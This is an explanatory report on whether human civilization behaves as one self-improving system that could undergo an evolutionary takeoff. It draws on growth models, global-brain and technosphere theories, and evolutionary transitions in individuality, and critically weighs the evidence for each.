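# Human civilization as a single self-modifying system, and whether it takes off

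## The claim and the premises it rests on

Human civilization is the sum of all human societies with their knowledge, institutions and technology. It changes the planet, and the changed planet in turn changes people. Some writers on evolution, economics and the future of technology also describe civilization as a single system, with parts so interdependent that studying them one at a time could not explain its behaviour. They hold that each round of change leaves the system better at making the next. The boldest say this has already become a runaway improvement, like the one others forecast for intelligent machines.

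Farming is the easiest example of how such a loop would run. A field of grain feeds more people than hunting and gathering on the same land. More people make more inventions, if only because there are more people to think of them. Some inventions, such as irrigation or the ox-drawn plough, raise the field's yield, so it feeds even more people. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) builds a model from two links of this kind. A larger population finds more ideas for everyone, because one person's use of an idea does not use it up, and the technology of the day limits how many people can live. Together the links imply that, over most of history, population should grow at a percentage rate proportional to its size. They do not imply that anyone gets richer. In the Malthusian theory that *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor 2011) examines, better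 technology raises income per head only for a while, and eventually leaves a larger population that is hardly better off.

World population growth did speed up. DeLong (1998) estimates the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 720 million in 1750 and 2.5 billion in 1950. It doubled about every 2,500 years between 10,000 BC and 1000 BC, and about every 110 years between 1750 and 1950. The rise was uneven (on DeLong's figures, growth was slower in the first millennium AD than in the one before it), and its shape alone does not prove that the loop caused it. The loop also ran too slowly to notice for most of human existence. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* dates anatomically modern humans to 200,000 years ago and describes technical progress as extremely slow for almost all of that time, with farming, metallurgy, writing and cities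 all appearing in the last 10,000 years.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that society is one living thing is much older than any equation for its growth. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian sociologist, treated society as an organism and wondered what served as its nervous system. The American geologist James Dwight Dana catalogued crustaceans on a Pacific voyage and decided that all evolution tends towards bigger heads. In 1864 he announced that the Earth had entered an "Era of Mind". Thomas Moynihan, in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, remarks that Dana found the pattern he wanted to find, and that Darwin thought the theory madness. It still helped to inspire the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky, who lectured in Paris in 1922 and 1923 and there met the palaeontologist and priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the mathematician Édouard Le Roy. Their discussions led to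 the concept of the "noosphere", a thinking layer that the living world grows around the planet. Teilhard used the word in an unpublished essay of May 1923 and Le Roy first put it in print in 1928, according to Vidal (2021), in *What is the Noosphere?*. Nobody defined the term precisely, and the biologist Julian Huxley complained that Teilhard might mean either thinking people and all their relations or the body of thought that people live in.

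The idea of runaway growth came from a separate source. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Francis Heylighen combined this idea with the older picture in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. In his account, people leave their solutions in a shared medium, such as a trodden path, a library or the web, where others find and improve them. Some of the improvements are to the medium itself, so later solutions spread faster. Heylighen expects a thinking system to grow out of this process and calls it the global brain, a name that goes back to a 1982 book by Peter Russell. When he extrapolated the growth, innovation became infinitely fast around 2040, though he did not put much weight on that date. He took this result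 as a sign that humanity was approaching a higher level of organisation, as single cells did when they became animals.

Tim Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, argues that Good's explosion doesn't need an ultraintelligent machine. It needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and he thinks "the man-machine civilisation" is such a system. No engineer could design a modern processor without computers, so machines already help to design machines. It doesn't matter to Tyler that individual people are not getting cleverer, because networks of people and machines do the designing. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also call the explosion "already here", but they argue from history. They think that earlier intelligence explosions came from new social units of thought and owed little to better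 individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond a single life. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

Both texts make a fair case that the thinking is collective, but neither shows that it is speeding up. Tyler borrows figures from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the largest animal nervous systems, which doubled in size about every fifteen million years, with robot controllers, whose processing power doubles every year or two. Size and processing power are different quantities, so the figures don't form a single trend. Tyler also says that the wider "technology explosion" is really another name for evolution. If that is all it is, it is hard to think of a finding that would count against it.

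### What would count as a takeoff

"Evolutionary takeoff" has no settled technical meaning. Economists use "takeoff" for the start of industrial growth, and AI researchers use it for a machine's rise in capability. Peter Russell's *The Evolutionary Explosion* uses the term in its title, while *A World of Views* (2014) uses "intelligence expansion" to include gradual gains as well as sudden ones. This report's working definition of an evolutionary takeoff is a lasting rise in the rate at which a civilization's capabilities improve, caused by its own earlier improvements.

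The rate in question is a percentage rate. An economy that grows by 2% every year adds more each year than it did the year before, but it has not taken off, because its rate has not risen. A century of faster growth followed by a relapse would not qualify either, nor would faster growth caused by a better climate. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) describes a case that looks more promising, in which average living standards rose very little for thousands of years and then climbed dramatically in less than two centuries. Whether earlier improvements caused that climb is a separate and harder question.

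A takeoff in this sense is also more modest than a singularity. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ideas that are often conflated: the singularity is the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement is the mechanism that drives the process. A civilization could improve itself recursively, and move from slow to faster growth as a result, without ever coming near a singularity.

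### The five premises

For the strong claim to hold, five things have to be true.

1. Civilization is one system.
2. By changing its surroundings, civilization changes itself.
3. Some of those changes improve its ability to make further changes.
4. The return on those changes is large enough for progress to speed up.
5. A finite planet does not stop the process first.

The first premise is that civilization is a single system, which it must be to improve itself as a whole. Versions of the claim differ in how much unity they require. Kremer's loop works wherever people can copy one another's ideas. He tested it partly on societies that could not have had technological contact, where a plough invented in one could not improve harvests in another, so for most of history there were several loops of different sizes. Heylighen's version requires much more unity, in the form of a global superorganism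 that includes humanity, its machines and most of the surrounding ecosystems. Some astrobiologists look for a "planetary intelligence", meaning knowledge that a planet's inhabitants gather and apply at the scale of the whole planet. Growth could speed up in Kremer's way even if nothing of that sort exists.

Few people would dispute that humans change their surroundings and then have to live with the result. Biologists call it niche construction when any organism changes its environment in ways that alter natural selection on itself or its descendants. A system modifies itself when it changes the parts or rules that govern its later behaviour, but the change need not be an improvement. *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* (2018) cites soil microbes that change the acidity of their surroundings so quickly that laboratory populations die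 out, and lists farming, cities and advanced warfare as human examples that could plausibly end the same way.

The claim also needs a separate, demanding premise about improvement. The gains from one cycle must add to the capacity for further gains, a test that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives when discussing research that people and machines carry out together. A better plough grows more wheat. Writing does that indirectly, but it meets the test because it also lets the next inventor begin where the last one stopped. A change to one component may fail the test, however useful it is. The work can be spread across people, machines and infrastructure rather than done by a single mind that rewrites itself, which is why the idea can apply to a civilization.

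A civilization might pass the test and still slow down, if each improvement made the next only slightly easier while the remaining problems got harder. Heylighen's approach allows for this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which restates his case for a global brain, grants that self-improvement on its own has diminishing returns, because reflection can correct an agent's mistakes but can't broaden its knowledge of the world beyond what its data allow. The paper therefore expects the large gains to come from billions of people interacting with the world and each other. That may be right, and it is a reason to expect growth, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how fast.

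The planet is another possible limit. People have left Earth for short periods, but as *Scaling the human niche* (2025) points out, none has yet reproduced in space, so the human niche is still a single world. The limit need not be a shortage. *Save 2050* (2026) notes that if energy use kept growing exponentially, waste heat could in the limiting case threaten the habitability of an Earth-like planet. The word "first" matters in the premise because a ceiling would rule out a takeoff only if the process met it before speeding up, not after some centuries of acceleration.

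### The growth exponent

The fourth premise has an exact form. Let x be some measure of capability, such as population or economic output, and suppose that the speed at which it grows depends on how much of it there already is:

dx/dt = k·x^p

The left side is the amount added per unit of time. The constant k scales that amount, and the power p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1). When p is 1, the rate is constant, as with compound interest. When p is above 1, the rate rises as x grows, and when p is below 1, the rate falls, although x keeps growing. Kremer's prediction, a growth rate proportional to population, is the case p = 2.

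Suppose that x starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year, so that k is 0.01. With p = 1, x doubles every 69 years. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 50 years and raises the growth rate to 2%, so the next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5. These intervals add up to 100 years, so in the equation x grows without limit as year 100 approaches. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 83 years and the second 117. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

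| Growth exponent p | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 | 117 | 166 | growth rate sinks towards zero |
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 69 | steady 1% a year |
| 1.1 | 67 | 62 | 58 | infinite at year 1,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | infinite at year 100 |

In the row for 1.1, the first doubling comes only two years sooner than under exponential growth. No historical record of population or output could reveal a gap that small, even though only the 1.1 curve reaches infinity in finite time.

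A growth equation with p above 1 gives an infinite value at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies the same equation for AI systems in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. He reads it as physicists often read the singularities in their models, as a sign that something the equation leaves out must take over before then. The equation might still describe a long stretch of history before it fails, just as exponential growth describes the early part of many processes that later level off.

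Ord adds two cautions that also apply to civilizations. The first is that changing the measure can change the exponent. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. The claim that civilization is speeding up is therefore incomplete unless we specify x, the quantity being measured.

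The other caution is that real improvement comes in steps, and a smooth equation leaves out how long each step takes. Ord shows that if each trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can outrun every exponential but never reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain on each trip. In the farming loop, a trip includes raising and teaching the next inventors, which takes nearly two decades. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, a civilization that depends on human inventors could speed up for a very long time, but it would not reach infinity at year 100 as the equation does.

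## What would make a planet-wide civilization one system

People who call civilization a single system mean very different things by it. *Gaia as Solaris* (Janković, Katić and Ćirković, 2022) describes a similar range of views about the biosphere, the sum of life on Earth. In the most modest view, the biosphere is one thing only in the sense that organisms affect each other and their surroundings. At the other extreme, the biosphere is conscious and acts on purpose. The paper names this extreme after Solaris, the planet in Stanisław Lem's 1961 novel whose ocean seems to be alive and perhaps intelligent. The plentiful evidence for the modest view is not evidence that the biosphere is conscious or acts on purpose.

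### Four senses of "one system"

Calling civilization "one system" can mean at least four things. *Interaction* means only that the parts affect one another. *Dependence* means the parts cannot survive apart. *Self-maintenance* means the whole keeps producing its own parts. *Goal pursuit* means the whole steers towards some state and corrects for disturbances. The table shows how each sense applies to an ant colony, to the world market, and to the Americas and Eurasia before Columbus's 1492 voyage.

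| | Ant colony | World market | Americas and Eurasia before 1492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | yes | yes | barely |
| Dependence | yes, for workers | for some parts | no |
| Self-maintenance | yes | only with the families, schools and states around it | each on its own |
| Goal pursuit | yes, as in choosing a nest | doubtful | no |

Almost anything passes the test of interaction. The world market passes easily, because a failed harvest in one country raises the price of bread in another. The two hemispheres before Columbus are a harder case. Norse sailors reached Newfoundland around the year 1000, and people traded across the Bering Strait, but neither contact made a noticeable difference in Mexico or China. The hemispheres did share an atmosphere, so methane from Asian rice fields drifted over the Andes. But if sharing an atmosphere were enough, even a lifeless planet with an atmosphere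 would be one system. The test therefore needs a threshold, such as that events in one part regularly change what people do in the other. Kremer's loop of people and ideas requires only interaction of about that strength.

Dependence is a harder test to pass. Ant colonies pass it, since a lone worker soon dies and in most species could not found a colony even if she lived. The world market passes only in part. Singapore imports nearly all its food and could not feed itself without trade, while a village that grows its own maize might not miss trade for months. The Americas and Eurasia clearly fail, since each supported cities and empires for centuries without the other. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, thinks humanity is probably less like ants than like sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live alone as well as together.

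The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called self-maintenance autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes. In a cell, enzymes make the molecules from which the cell builds more enzymes. The cell takes in food and gives off waste, but its organisation comes from inside, because its components produce one another. This property is called organisational closure. An ant colony is also closed in this sense, because the queen lays eggs, the workers raise them into new workers, and those workers feed the queen and repair the nest.

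The world market is not closed, because trade does not produce traders. Families raise them, schools teach them and courts enforce their contracts. A country isn't closed either, because it imports people, goods and knowledge. Heylighen concludes that only global society as a whole is closed, and he thinks this explains why sociologists have disagreed for so long about which social systems are autopoietic. His rule implies that there were at least two closed systems before 1492, because the Americas and Eurasia each produced their own people, crops and tools. The single system is therefore only about five centuries old.

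Maturana and Varela also required an autopoietic system to make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane, and global society doesn't make one. Heylighen replies that a hermit crab lives in a borrowed shell and is still considered fully alive. Global society can likewise use the atmosphere above it and the rock beneath it as its boundary. He adds that police and armies work as an immune system, telling insiders from outsiders. The crab example answers the objection well enough, but the immune system comparison is weaker because most armies exist to defend one part of global society against another.

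Heylighen also notes that animals, unlike plants, cannot live on air and minerals, and need food that other organisms have already organised into vitamins and proteins. Society likewise relies on trees and on fossil fuels that plants formed millions of years ago. He therefore concedes that autopoiesis comes in degrees. This weakens his case more than the previous concession, because a large country that makes most of what it needs is then also autopoietic to a fair degree, and global society is no longer the only candidate.

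A system can pursue a goal without having a mind. In cybernetics, the science of goal-directed systems, a system pursues a goal if it counteracts disturbances that take it off its preferred course, as a thermostat does. An ant colony does this when it picks a new nest site, though no single ant decides for the rest. Heylighen treats the market as a similarly distributed control system. When a good runs short, its price rises and draws in new supplies without a planner. But the balance the market returns to shifts with what people want and can pay for, so it is hard to name a goal that belongs to the market rather than to its buyers and sellers.

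### Planetary intelligence

The most detailed attempt to say what unity on a planetary scale would involve is *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), by the astrobiologists Frank, Grinspoon and Walker. It defines planetary intelligence as "the acquisition and application of collective knowledge" on a planetary scale, where that knowledge is part of how the planet's coupled systems of air, water, rock and life work. The feedback loops have to be global in scale, coordination and operation, so the sum of many local activities would not qualify.

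Frank and colleagues deliberately use the word "knowledge" broadly, to cover more than human beings. Bacteria sense chemicals, signal to one another, and switch genes on when enough neighbours are present, and some hunt in packs. If microbes know things in this minimal sense, they suggest, microbial feedbacks might have amounted to knowledge at the level of the biosphere billions of years before anyone built a tool.

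They propose that a planet with this kind of intelligence would have five properties, and oxygen gives an example of each. The first is emergence, in which the whole behaves in ways nobody could predict from its parts alone, and then changes how those parts behave. Cyanobacteria together filled the atmosphere with oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago, which no single bacterium could have done, and the oxygen made far more energetic forms of metabolism possible. The second is information flow on networks. Chemical reactions link air, sea, rock and living things, so a change in one affects the rest. In one proposed feedback, methane-producing microbes help keep oxygen below 30% of the atmosphere.

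The third property, semantic information, is information that means something to its receiver. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication leaves meaning out. Anyone could calculate the slope of a sugar gradient in water, but the slope matters only if there is a cell to swim up it. Oxygen levels can likewise rise and fall on a lifeless planet, but nothing there responds to them as a signal. The fourth property is being a complex adaptive system, in which partly independent agents produce large patterns that in turn influence the agents. Following the computer scientist John Holland, Frank and colleagues expect such a system to make boundaries that let some things through and keep others out. Their candidate is the ozone layer, which forms from the oxygen that life produces and filters incoming sunlight, though they admit that this is highly speculative. The last property is autopoiesis,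 which a biosphere has if it maintains the conditions for its own existence.

These five properties overlap a good deal. Any complex adaptive system has emergent patterns and a network of interactions, and Frank and colleagues accept that the usual definitions of such systems already include many of the features they list. They give no unit or threshold for any of the properties, so nobody can yet measure how much planetary intelligence a world has. The properties work better as a checklist for comparing stages in a planet's history, which is mainly how Frank and colleagues use them.

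| Stage | Earth's example | How life or technology acts on the planet | What the air might look like from afar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | the Archean eon | too few feedbacks to shape it strongly | mostly carbon dioxide, close to chemical equilibrium |
| Mature biosphere | from about 2.5 billion years ago | strong feedbacks, some of them stabilising | rich in oxygen, far from equilibrium |
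| Immature technosphere | today | strong effects that nobody intends | new pollutants, altered carbon dioxide and methane |
| Mature technosphere | none known | deliberate feedbacks that keep civilization and biosphere stable | gases held at levels that suit both |

The technosphere is the planetary layer made up of the world's technology and the human activity that runs it. Frank and colleagues think that ours, with its networks of trade, communication and government, already has most of the five properties. It lacks autopoiesis, the ability of a system to renew the processes it depends on, because industrial civilization is damaging the climate and the living world that sustain it. They therefore rank today's Earth below the Earth of a billion years ago, when microbial feedbacks kept the biosphere going without any planning.

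The ranking appears as a bar chart, but the bars are described as schematic and aren't based on measurements. Researchers believe that early life also disrupted the climate, when the first methane-producing microbes altered the atmosphere enough to trigger a global glaciation. So the ranking compares a biosphere that had a billion years or more to stabilize with a technosphere a few centuries old. It may still be correct about their current states, but it doesn't show whether technospheres usually mature.

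The response to ozone loss is the best case for calling civilization one system. Manufacturers had put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and spray cans, and the gases thinned the ozone layer. Knowledge of this damage led governments to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out CFCs. But Frank and colleagues call this only a "nascent" example, because individuals and governments made the decisions locally. *Forms of Agency in the Earth System* adds that humanity's new collective agency has so far been better at causing global changes than at reversing them.

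The word "nascent" is hard to reconcile with another part of the theory. Frank and colleagues also say that a planetary intelligence needs no central authority, and that even a benevolent dictator would not count, because the control would be local. If a dictator and a treaty between governments are both too local, it isn't obvious what would qualify. They probably want a standing loop, in which monitoring and response are a normal part of how the planet works and happen without an emergency to prompt them. The ozone treaty partly meets that standard, and they see early efforts to find dangerous asteroids as another start.

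### Haff's technosphere

The word "technosphere" comes from Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University. He is much less hopeful than Frank and colleagues that anyone could steer the technosphere. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) argues that large-scale technology has "quasi-autonomous" dynamics. Two of his six rules concern the gap in size between people and the systems around them. Under the rule of inaccessibility, large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence their human parts. An airline network, for example, reaches a passenger only through things of roughly human size, such as a ticket or a seat. Under the rule of impotence, most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems either.

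Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, gives a fuller argument that the technosphere, like the weather, is largely beyond human control. He includes in it most of the world's people, their farm animals and soils, and their computers, artworks, armies and nation states. Nobody designed the whole. It grew piecemeal, through feedbacks that most people knew nothing about, and it has kept running on a global scale for years although nobody understands how it all works. Haff infers that it must have more ways of behaving than its supposed controllers know of or could regulate. He draws on W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, who showed that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must correct.

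Haff also argues that the technosphere has a purpose, because every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. A system can have this purpose without being conscious or intending anything, but it must compel its parts to support that purpose or give them incentives to do so. A nurse drives to work because her salary pays the rent. The petrol she buys helps keep a refinery open, although nobody ordered her to support the oil industry and she may well disapprove of it.

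The argument about control is stronger than the argument about purpose. No one can redirect world transport just by deciding to, and the nurse's case shows how people keep a system going without choosing it. But if every system has a purpose of its own, then so do rivers and thunderstorms, and having a purpose doesn't distinguish the technosphere from them. To show that the technosphere pursues goals, Haff would have to show that it corrects for disturbances rather than merely continuing until something stops it.

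Other writers think Haff dismisses human agency too quickly. A post on the website Gaian Systems objects that he treats people as captured parts, like the free-living cells that became animal bodies, and insists that a "humane technosphere" is conceivable. *Why we can regain agency and how* (2019) argues that scientists who tell people they have lost control may help to make it so. Turner (2025), in *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, believes that people can rein in the technosphere, but thinks they will need new technology for handling vast amounts of data as well as limits on existing technology. Haff replies to such critics that physical necessity decides which humane goals are achievable, whatever people would prefer.

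The replacement of CFCs is a fair test of the disagreement. Governments deliberately changed a worldwide industry, so "beyond human control" is too strong if it means that deliberate change never works. But the industry kept making refrigerators with different chemicals, and the change did not threaten the energy supply that Haff thinks the technosphere needs to survive. Haff would find it much harder to explain a deliberate, lasting change to that supply.

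### The case for a global brain

Heylighen accepts much of this picture but expects the system to become more intelligent. His case for a global brain begins with ants. An ant that has found food lays a scent trail on its way home, and other ants follow the trail and reinforce it. Good trails get stronger and poor ones fade, so the network of trails works as a memory outside any ant's head. Biologists call this kind of indirect cooperation stigmergy. While the network is young, it is natural to describe the ants as shaping the trails. Once it is large and stable, each ant mostly follows it and adds very little, so Heylighen finds it simpler to describe the trails as directing the ants, a change he describes as the medium becoming a mediator.

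Heylighen thinks the web is changing in the same way. Someone who links to a useful page makes it easier for others to find, and Google's PageRank algorithm combines direct and indirect links into a ranking that no one person chose. He compares this with learning in the brain, where successful connections strengthen and the rest weaken. He and his student Johan Bollen worked out rules that would let the web strengthen its busiest paths and add shortcuts, although in 2007 nobody had yet applied them to the whole web. Ranking alone produces nothing new, so he also includes a creative kind of stigmergy, as when a wasp adds a cell to a nest and gives the next wasp a new place to build.

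Search rankings such as PageRank gather the choices of millions of people who never meet, and then guide what the next million read. Information flows through the network, and the whole influences its parts. But *Conceptions of a Global Brain* separates three versions of the idea, in which the global brain is a social organism, a universal system of knowledge or a new level of consciousness. PageRank supports only the version about knowledge, because a system of knowledge can reorganise itself around its users without becoming an organism or conscious.

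The comparison with ants also leaves out conflict. Ants on a trail are bringing food to the same nest, while people on the web compete for attention and money, and some of them cheat. Heylighen acknowledged this. He described the internet as efficient at moving information but messy as a society, full of overload and cybercrime, because it had grown too fast for institutions to keep up, though he expected them to catch up. He had been more doubtful in 1995, when he and the psychologist Donald Campbell concluded, according to the summary in *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, that humanity was not yet a superorganism and faced serious obstacles to further integration. *Information-energy metasystem model* argues that a superorganism is developing, but that present-day human control systems seem inadequate for settling on a stable global goal.

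### States, votes and descriptions

All these accounts face the objection that states and firms still make the decisions. No planetary body sets the price of oil or the number of warships. Frank and colleagues would reply that complex adaptive systems normally work this way, with local interactions producing global order, and ant colonies do act as wholes without a leader. This shows that civilization could be one system without central control, but not that it is one. The reply also leaves the problem of free-riders, parts that benefit without contributing and so tend to do better than their neighbours. Janković and colleagues regard this as the most important argument against a tightly unified biosphere. They answer that biospheres without free-riders would be less likely to go extinct, but that kind of selection requires a population of biospheres, and humanity has only one civilization.

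An objection from economics concerns goals. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when at least two voters each rank three or more options, no voting rule can meet four conditions that one might reasonably ask of it. First, the rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Second, if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must place A above B. Third, the collective order of A and B must depend only on how the voters order those two. Fourth, no single voter can always get their way.

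Majority voting can fail to settle on a policy. Suppose three blocs of equal weight are choosing between fast cuts in emissions, slow cuts, and adapting to a warmer world. From best to worst, the first bloc ranks them fast, slow, adapt; the second ranks them slow, adapt, fast; and the third ranks them adapt, fast, slow. Fast cuts then beat slow cuts, slow cuts beat adaptation, and adaptation beats fast cuts, each by two blocs to one. Whichever policy the world adopts, a majority prefers another.

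Frank and colleagues raise the theorem but overstate it when they conclude that a collective's ranking cannot reflect its members' rankings in any procedural way. The theorem rules out only a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions for every possible set of rankings. If the third bloc had ranked the options adapt, slow, fast, slow cuts would have beaten both alternatives, with no cycle. More generally, when the options lie along one scale and every voter prefers those nearer to a favourite point, majority voting among an odd number of voters gives a consistent result. The theorem also applies to parliaments and company boards, which still manage to pursue goals. A system needs a target in order to steer, but it can have one without ranking all its options. To save the ozone layer, for example, governments only had to agree that CFCs should be reduced.

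A more basic worry is that calling civilization a "system" may be a choice of description. Heylighen half concedes this, saying that how useful it is to model society as a superorganism matters more than whether it strictly is one. He calls this approach the "collective stance", a term he borrows from Brian Gaines. But the usefulness of a description depends on the world as well as on the person describing it. Meteorologists treat a hurricane as one thing because they can forecast its path without following every parcel of air, and no one could do the same with an arbitrary thousand cubic kilometres of sky. A hurricane has no goals, though, so forecasting something successfully as a whole can show that the whole is real without showing that it has goals.

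### How to tell a real whole from a convenient description

Each sense of "one system" needs a different test. We can test whether regions depend on each other by looking at what happens when a link between them is cut. If two regions stop trading and both carry on much as before, they were not parts of one system in this sense, however much they had traded. Testing whether a system maintains itself would mean removing a component and seeing whether the rest replace it without outside help. Embargoes, wars and disasters provide rough versions of both tests, although they usually disrupt many things at once.

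Showing that a system pursues a goal requires a stricter test. Suppose something pushes a planetary quantity, such as the amount of ozone, away from its usual level, and the usual correction is unavailable. If the system pursues a goal, other parts of it should restore the quantity in a different way. An ant colony passes this test if the ants establish a new trail when something blocks their best one. A civilization would pass if new sources of ozone-destroying gas kept appearing in different industries and countries, and different bodies noticed and stopped them each time.

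Even that would not settle the matter, because each part might have had its own reasons to act. The test also needs a rival model that includes only the states and firms, with their interests, information and dealings with one another. If a model with a goal for the whole predicts the corrections better, especially in cases not used to build either model, that goal helps explain something the separate parts do not. If the rival model predicts them equally well, "one system" is shorthand for the states and firms acting separately and dealing with one another. In the ozone case, the rival model would predict much the same treaty, because governments wanted to protect their own citizens from ultraviolet light and the chemical industry could make substitutes.

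## Whether human society is becoming an individual in the biological sense

An animal's body is one system made of many cells, but its distant ancestors were single cells that each fed, moved and reproduced alone. Biologists call the change from free-living cells to animals an evolutionary transition in individuality, and they use the same term for the change from solitary insects to ant colonies. Some researchers think human society is now going through such a transition. If they are right, a known process could make civilization more of a single system over time.

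### How separate organisms become one

Some green algae still live at the stages in between. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) ranks three of them. *Chlamydomonas* lives as single cells, and *Gonium* is a simple cluster of cells. *Volvox* has two kinds of cell, and some of its cells form an outer shell that works rather like a tissue.

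Cells that stay together can do things a lone cell can't, but cheats can exploit their cooperation. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more copies of itself, even if the body suffers. ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 16* describes cancer as this kind of selection among the cells of one body, and adds that bodies have evolved elaborate ways to suppress it. One safeguard is that each body starts from a single fertilised egg, so nearly all its cells carry the same genes and gain from the same outcomes. Honeybee workers use a cruder method, eating the eggs that other workers lay.

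The most drastic safeguard is a division of reproductive labour. Only eggs and sperm can found a new animal, and in most ant colonies the queen lays nearly all the eggs. A liver cell or a sterile worker can pass on its genes only by helping the body or the colony to reproduce. Selection then acts mainly on whole bodies and colonies. Better-organised colonies leave more daughter colonies, which inherit that organisation, and over many generations this produces castes that would not have evolved for the benefit of individual ants.

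Biologists disagree about when a group becomes an individual. *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* says this happens when selection between groups outweighs selection within them, and considers humans a likely case. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* treats individuality as a matter of degree, but its main threshold is an irreversible bodily commitment to being a helper, which no human society has reached. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, use an equally demanding definition, in which organisms that once reproduced independently now do so only inside a larger individual. They distinguish this from the appearance of a new way of passing on information, such as language, though the two often go together.

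### Twelve thousand years of growing societies

Yohay Carmel, an environmental scientist at the Technion in Israel, tried to use numbers instead of analogies. He and Ayelet Shavit had compared several multicellular organisms and insect colonies and found a similar sequence in all of them. The new whole grew by many orders of magnitude and its parts became more specialised. Early on, the parts became unable to live separately, which seemed to drive the process. In *Human societal development* (2023), Carmel looked for the same sequence in human history.

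For each date, he assessed the size, specialization and inseparability of the largest polity, meaning a politically organised society such as a tribe, city-state or empire. Size is the number of people in the polity, and specialization is roughly the number of different occupations. Inseparability is the inability of a person or small group to break away, survive and raise children without help from another society.

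| Date | Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 15,000 years ago | tribes made up of small bands | hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| 15,000–12,000 years ago | Natufian villages of the Levant | a few thousand | no sign of an increase |
| about 8,600 years ago | Çatalhöyük, in Anatolia | at least 3,500 | no sign of an increase |
| from 5,800 years ago | Uruk, in Mesopotamia | 40,000 at its peak, or 90,000 with its hinterland | more than 10 |
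| from 5,100 years ago | unified Egypt | 0.9 million, later 1.6 million | more than 60 by 3,900 years ago |
| 2,500 years ago | Achaemenid Persia | 17 to 35 million | not given |
| about 2,000 years ago | Roman Empire | tens of millions | several hundred |
| AD 1500 | China | over 100 million | not given |
| since 1982 | China | over 1 billion | 5,412 (on a US list) |

Carmel puts the growth of human societies at seven orders of magnitude, from hundreds of people to billions. But the tribes of a few hundred date from before 15,000 years ago, so the growth over the last 12,000 years is closer to six. The unit being measured also changes. Trade, architecture and burial customs linked the Natufian villages, but Carmel doesn't claim that they shared a government. If a trading network counts as one society at the start of the survey, it is hard to see why later ones don't.

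The growth of the largest polity did not steadily speed up. Its population went from thousands to millions in about 1,300 years. It passed 10 million around 500 BC, took another two thousand years to reach 100 million, and then took fewer than 500 to reach a billion. China made that last jump mostly through births. A population can grow tenfold without its members becoming more dependent on one another, so we can infer little from the jump about whether society is becoming an individual.

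The number of occupations has certainly risen, but nobody knows by how much. An Egyptian text from about 1900 BC describes 20 trades, and other texts of the period bring the total above 60, but none of them was meant to be a complete list. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did set out to list every occupation, and it can raise its total simply by splitting one occupation into two.

Carmel says inseparability is impossible to quantify because there are no data. He reasons that hunter-gatherers and early farmers each knew most of what their group knew, so a few families could leave and start again, as Polynesian settlers did on Rapa Nui (Easter Island) in the twelfth or thirteenth century. A potter from Uruk could not also farm, weave and smelt metal, so he treats inseparability as nearly complete from the first city-states onwards. This is plausible, but he deduces it from the number of occupations,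 so the survey really has only two measures.

Carmel's curve of polity size can never fall, because he includes a polity only when it sets a new record and deliberately ignores recessions. The fall of Rome, for example, leaves no trace in it. Until about 2,000 years ago the record-holders were mostly in southwest Asia, and he leaves the comparison of independent regions to a later study, so the survey follows a single line of history. He takes the frequent collapse of polities as a sign that the transition is in its "embryonic phase", so on his reading neither growth nor collapse counts as evidence against the transition.

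Carmel accepts that each of his three trends could have another cause, and he offers four predictions that have not yet been tested. As societies become more complex, they should control their members more closely, which researchers could measure by counting new regulations each year. They should also meet more of people's basic needs, which the number of government ministries might roughly measure. Courts should settle more disputes between the state and an individual in the state's favour, and climate should have less and less effect on population size.

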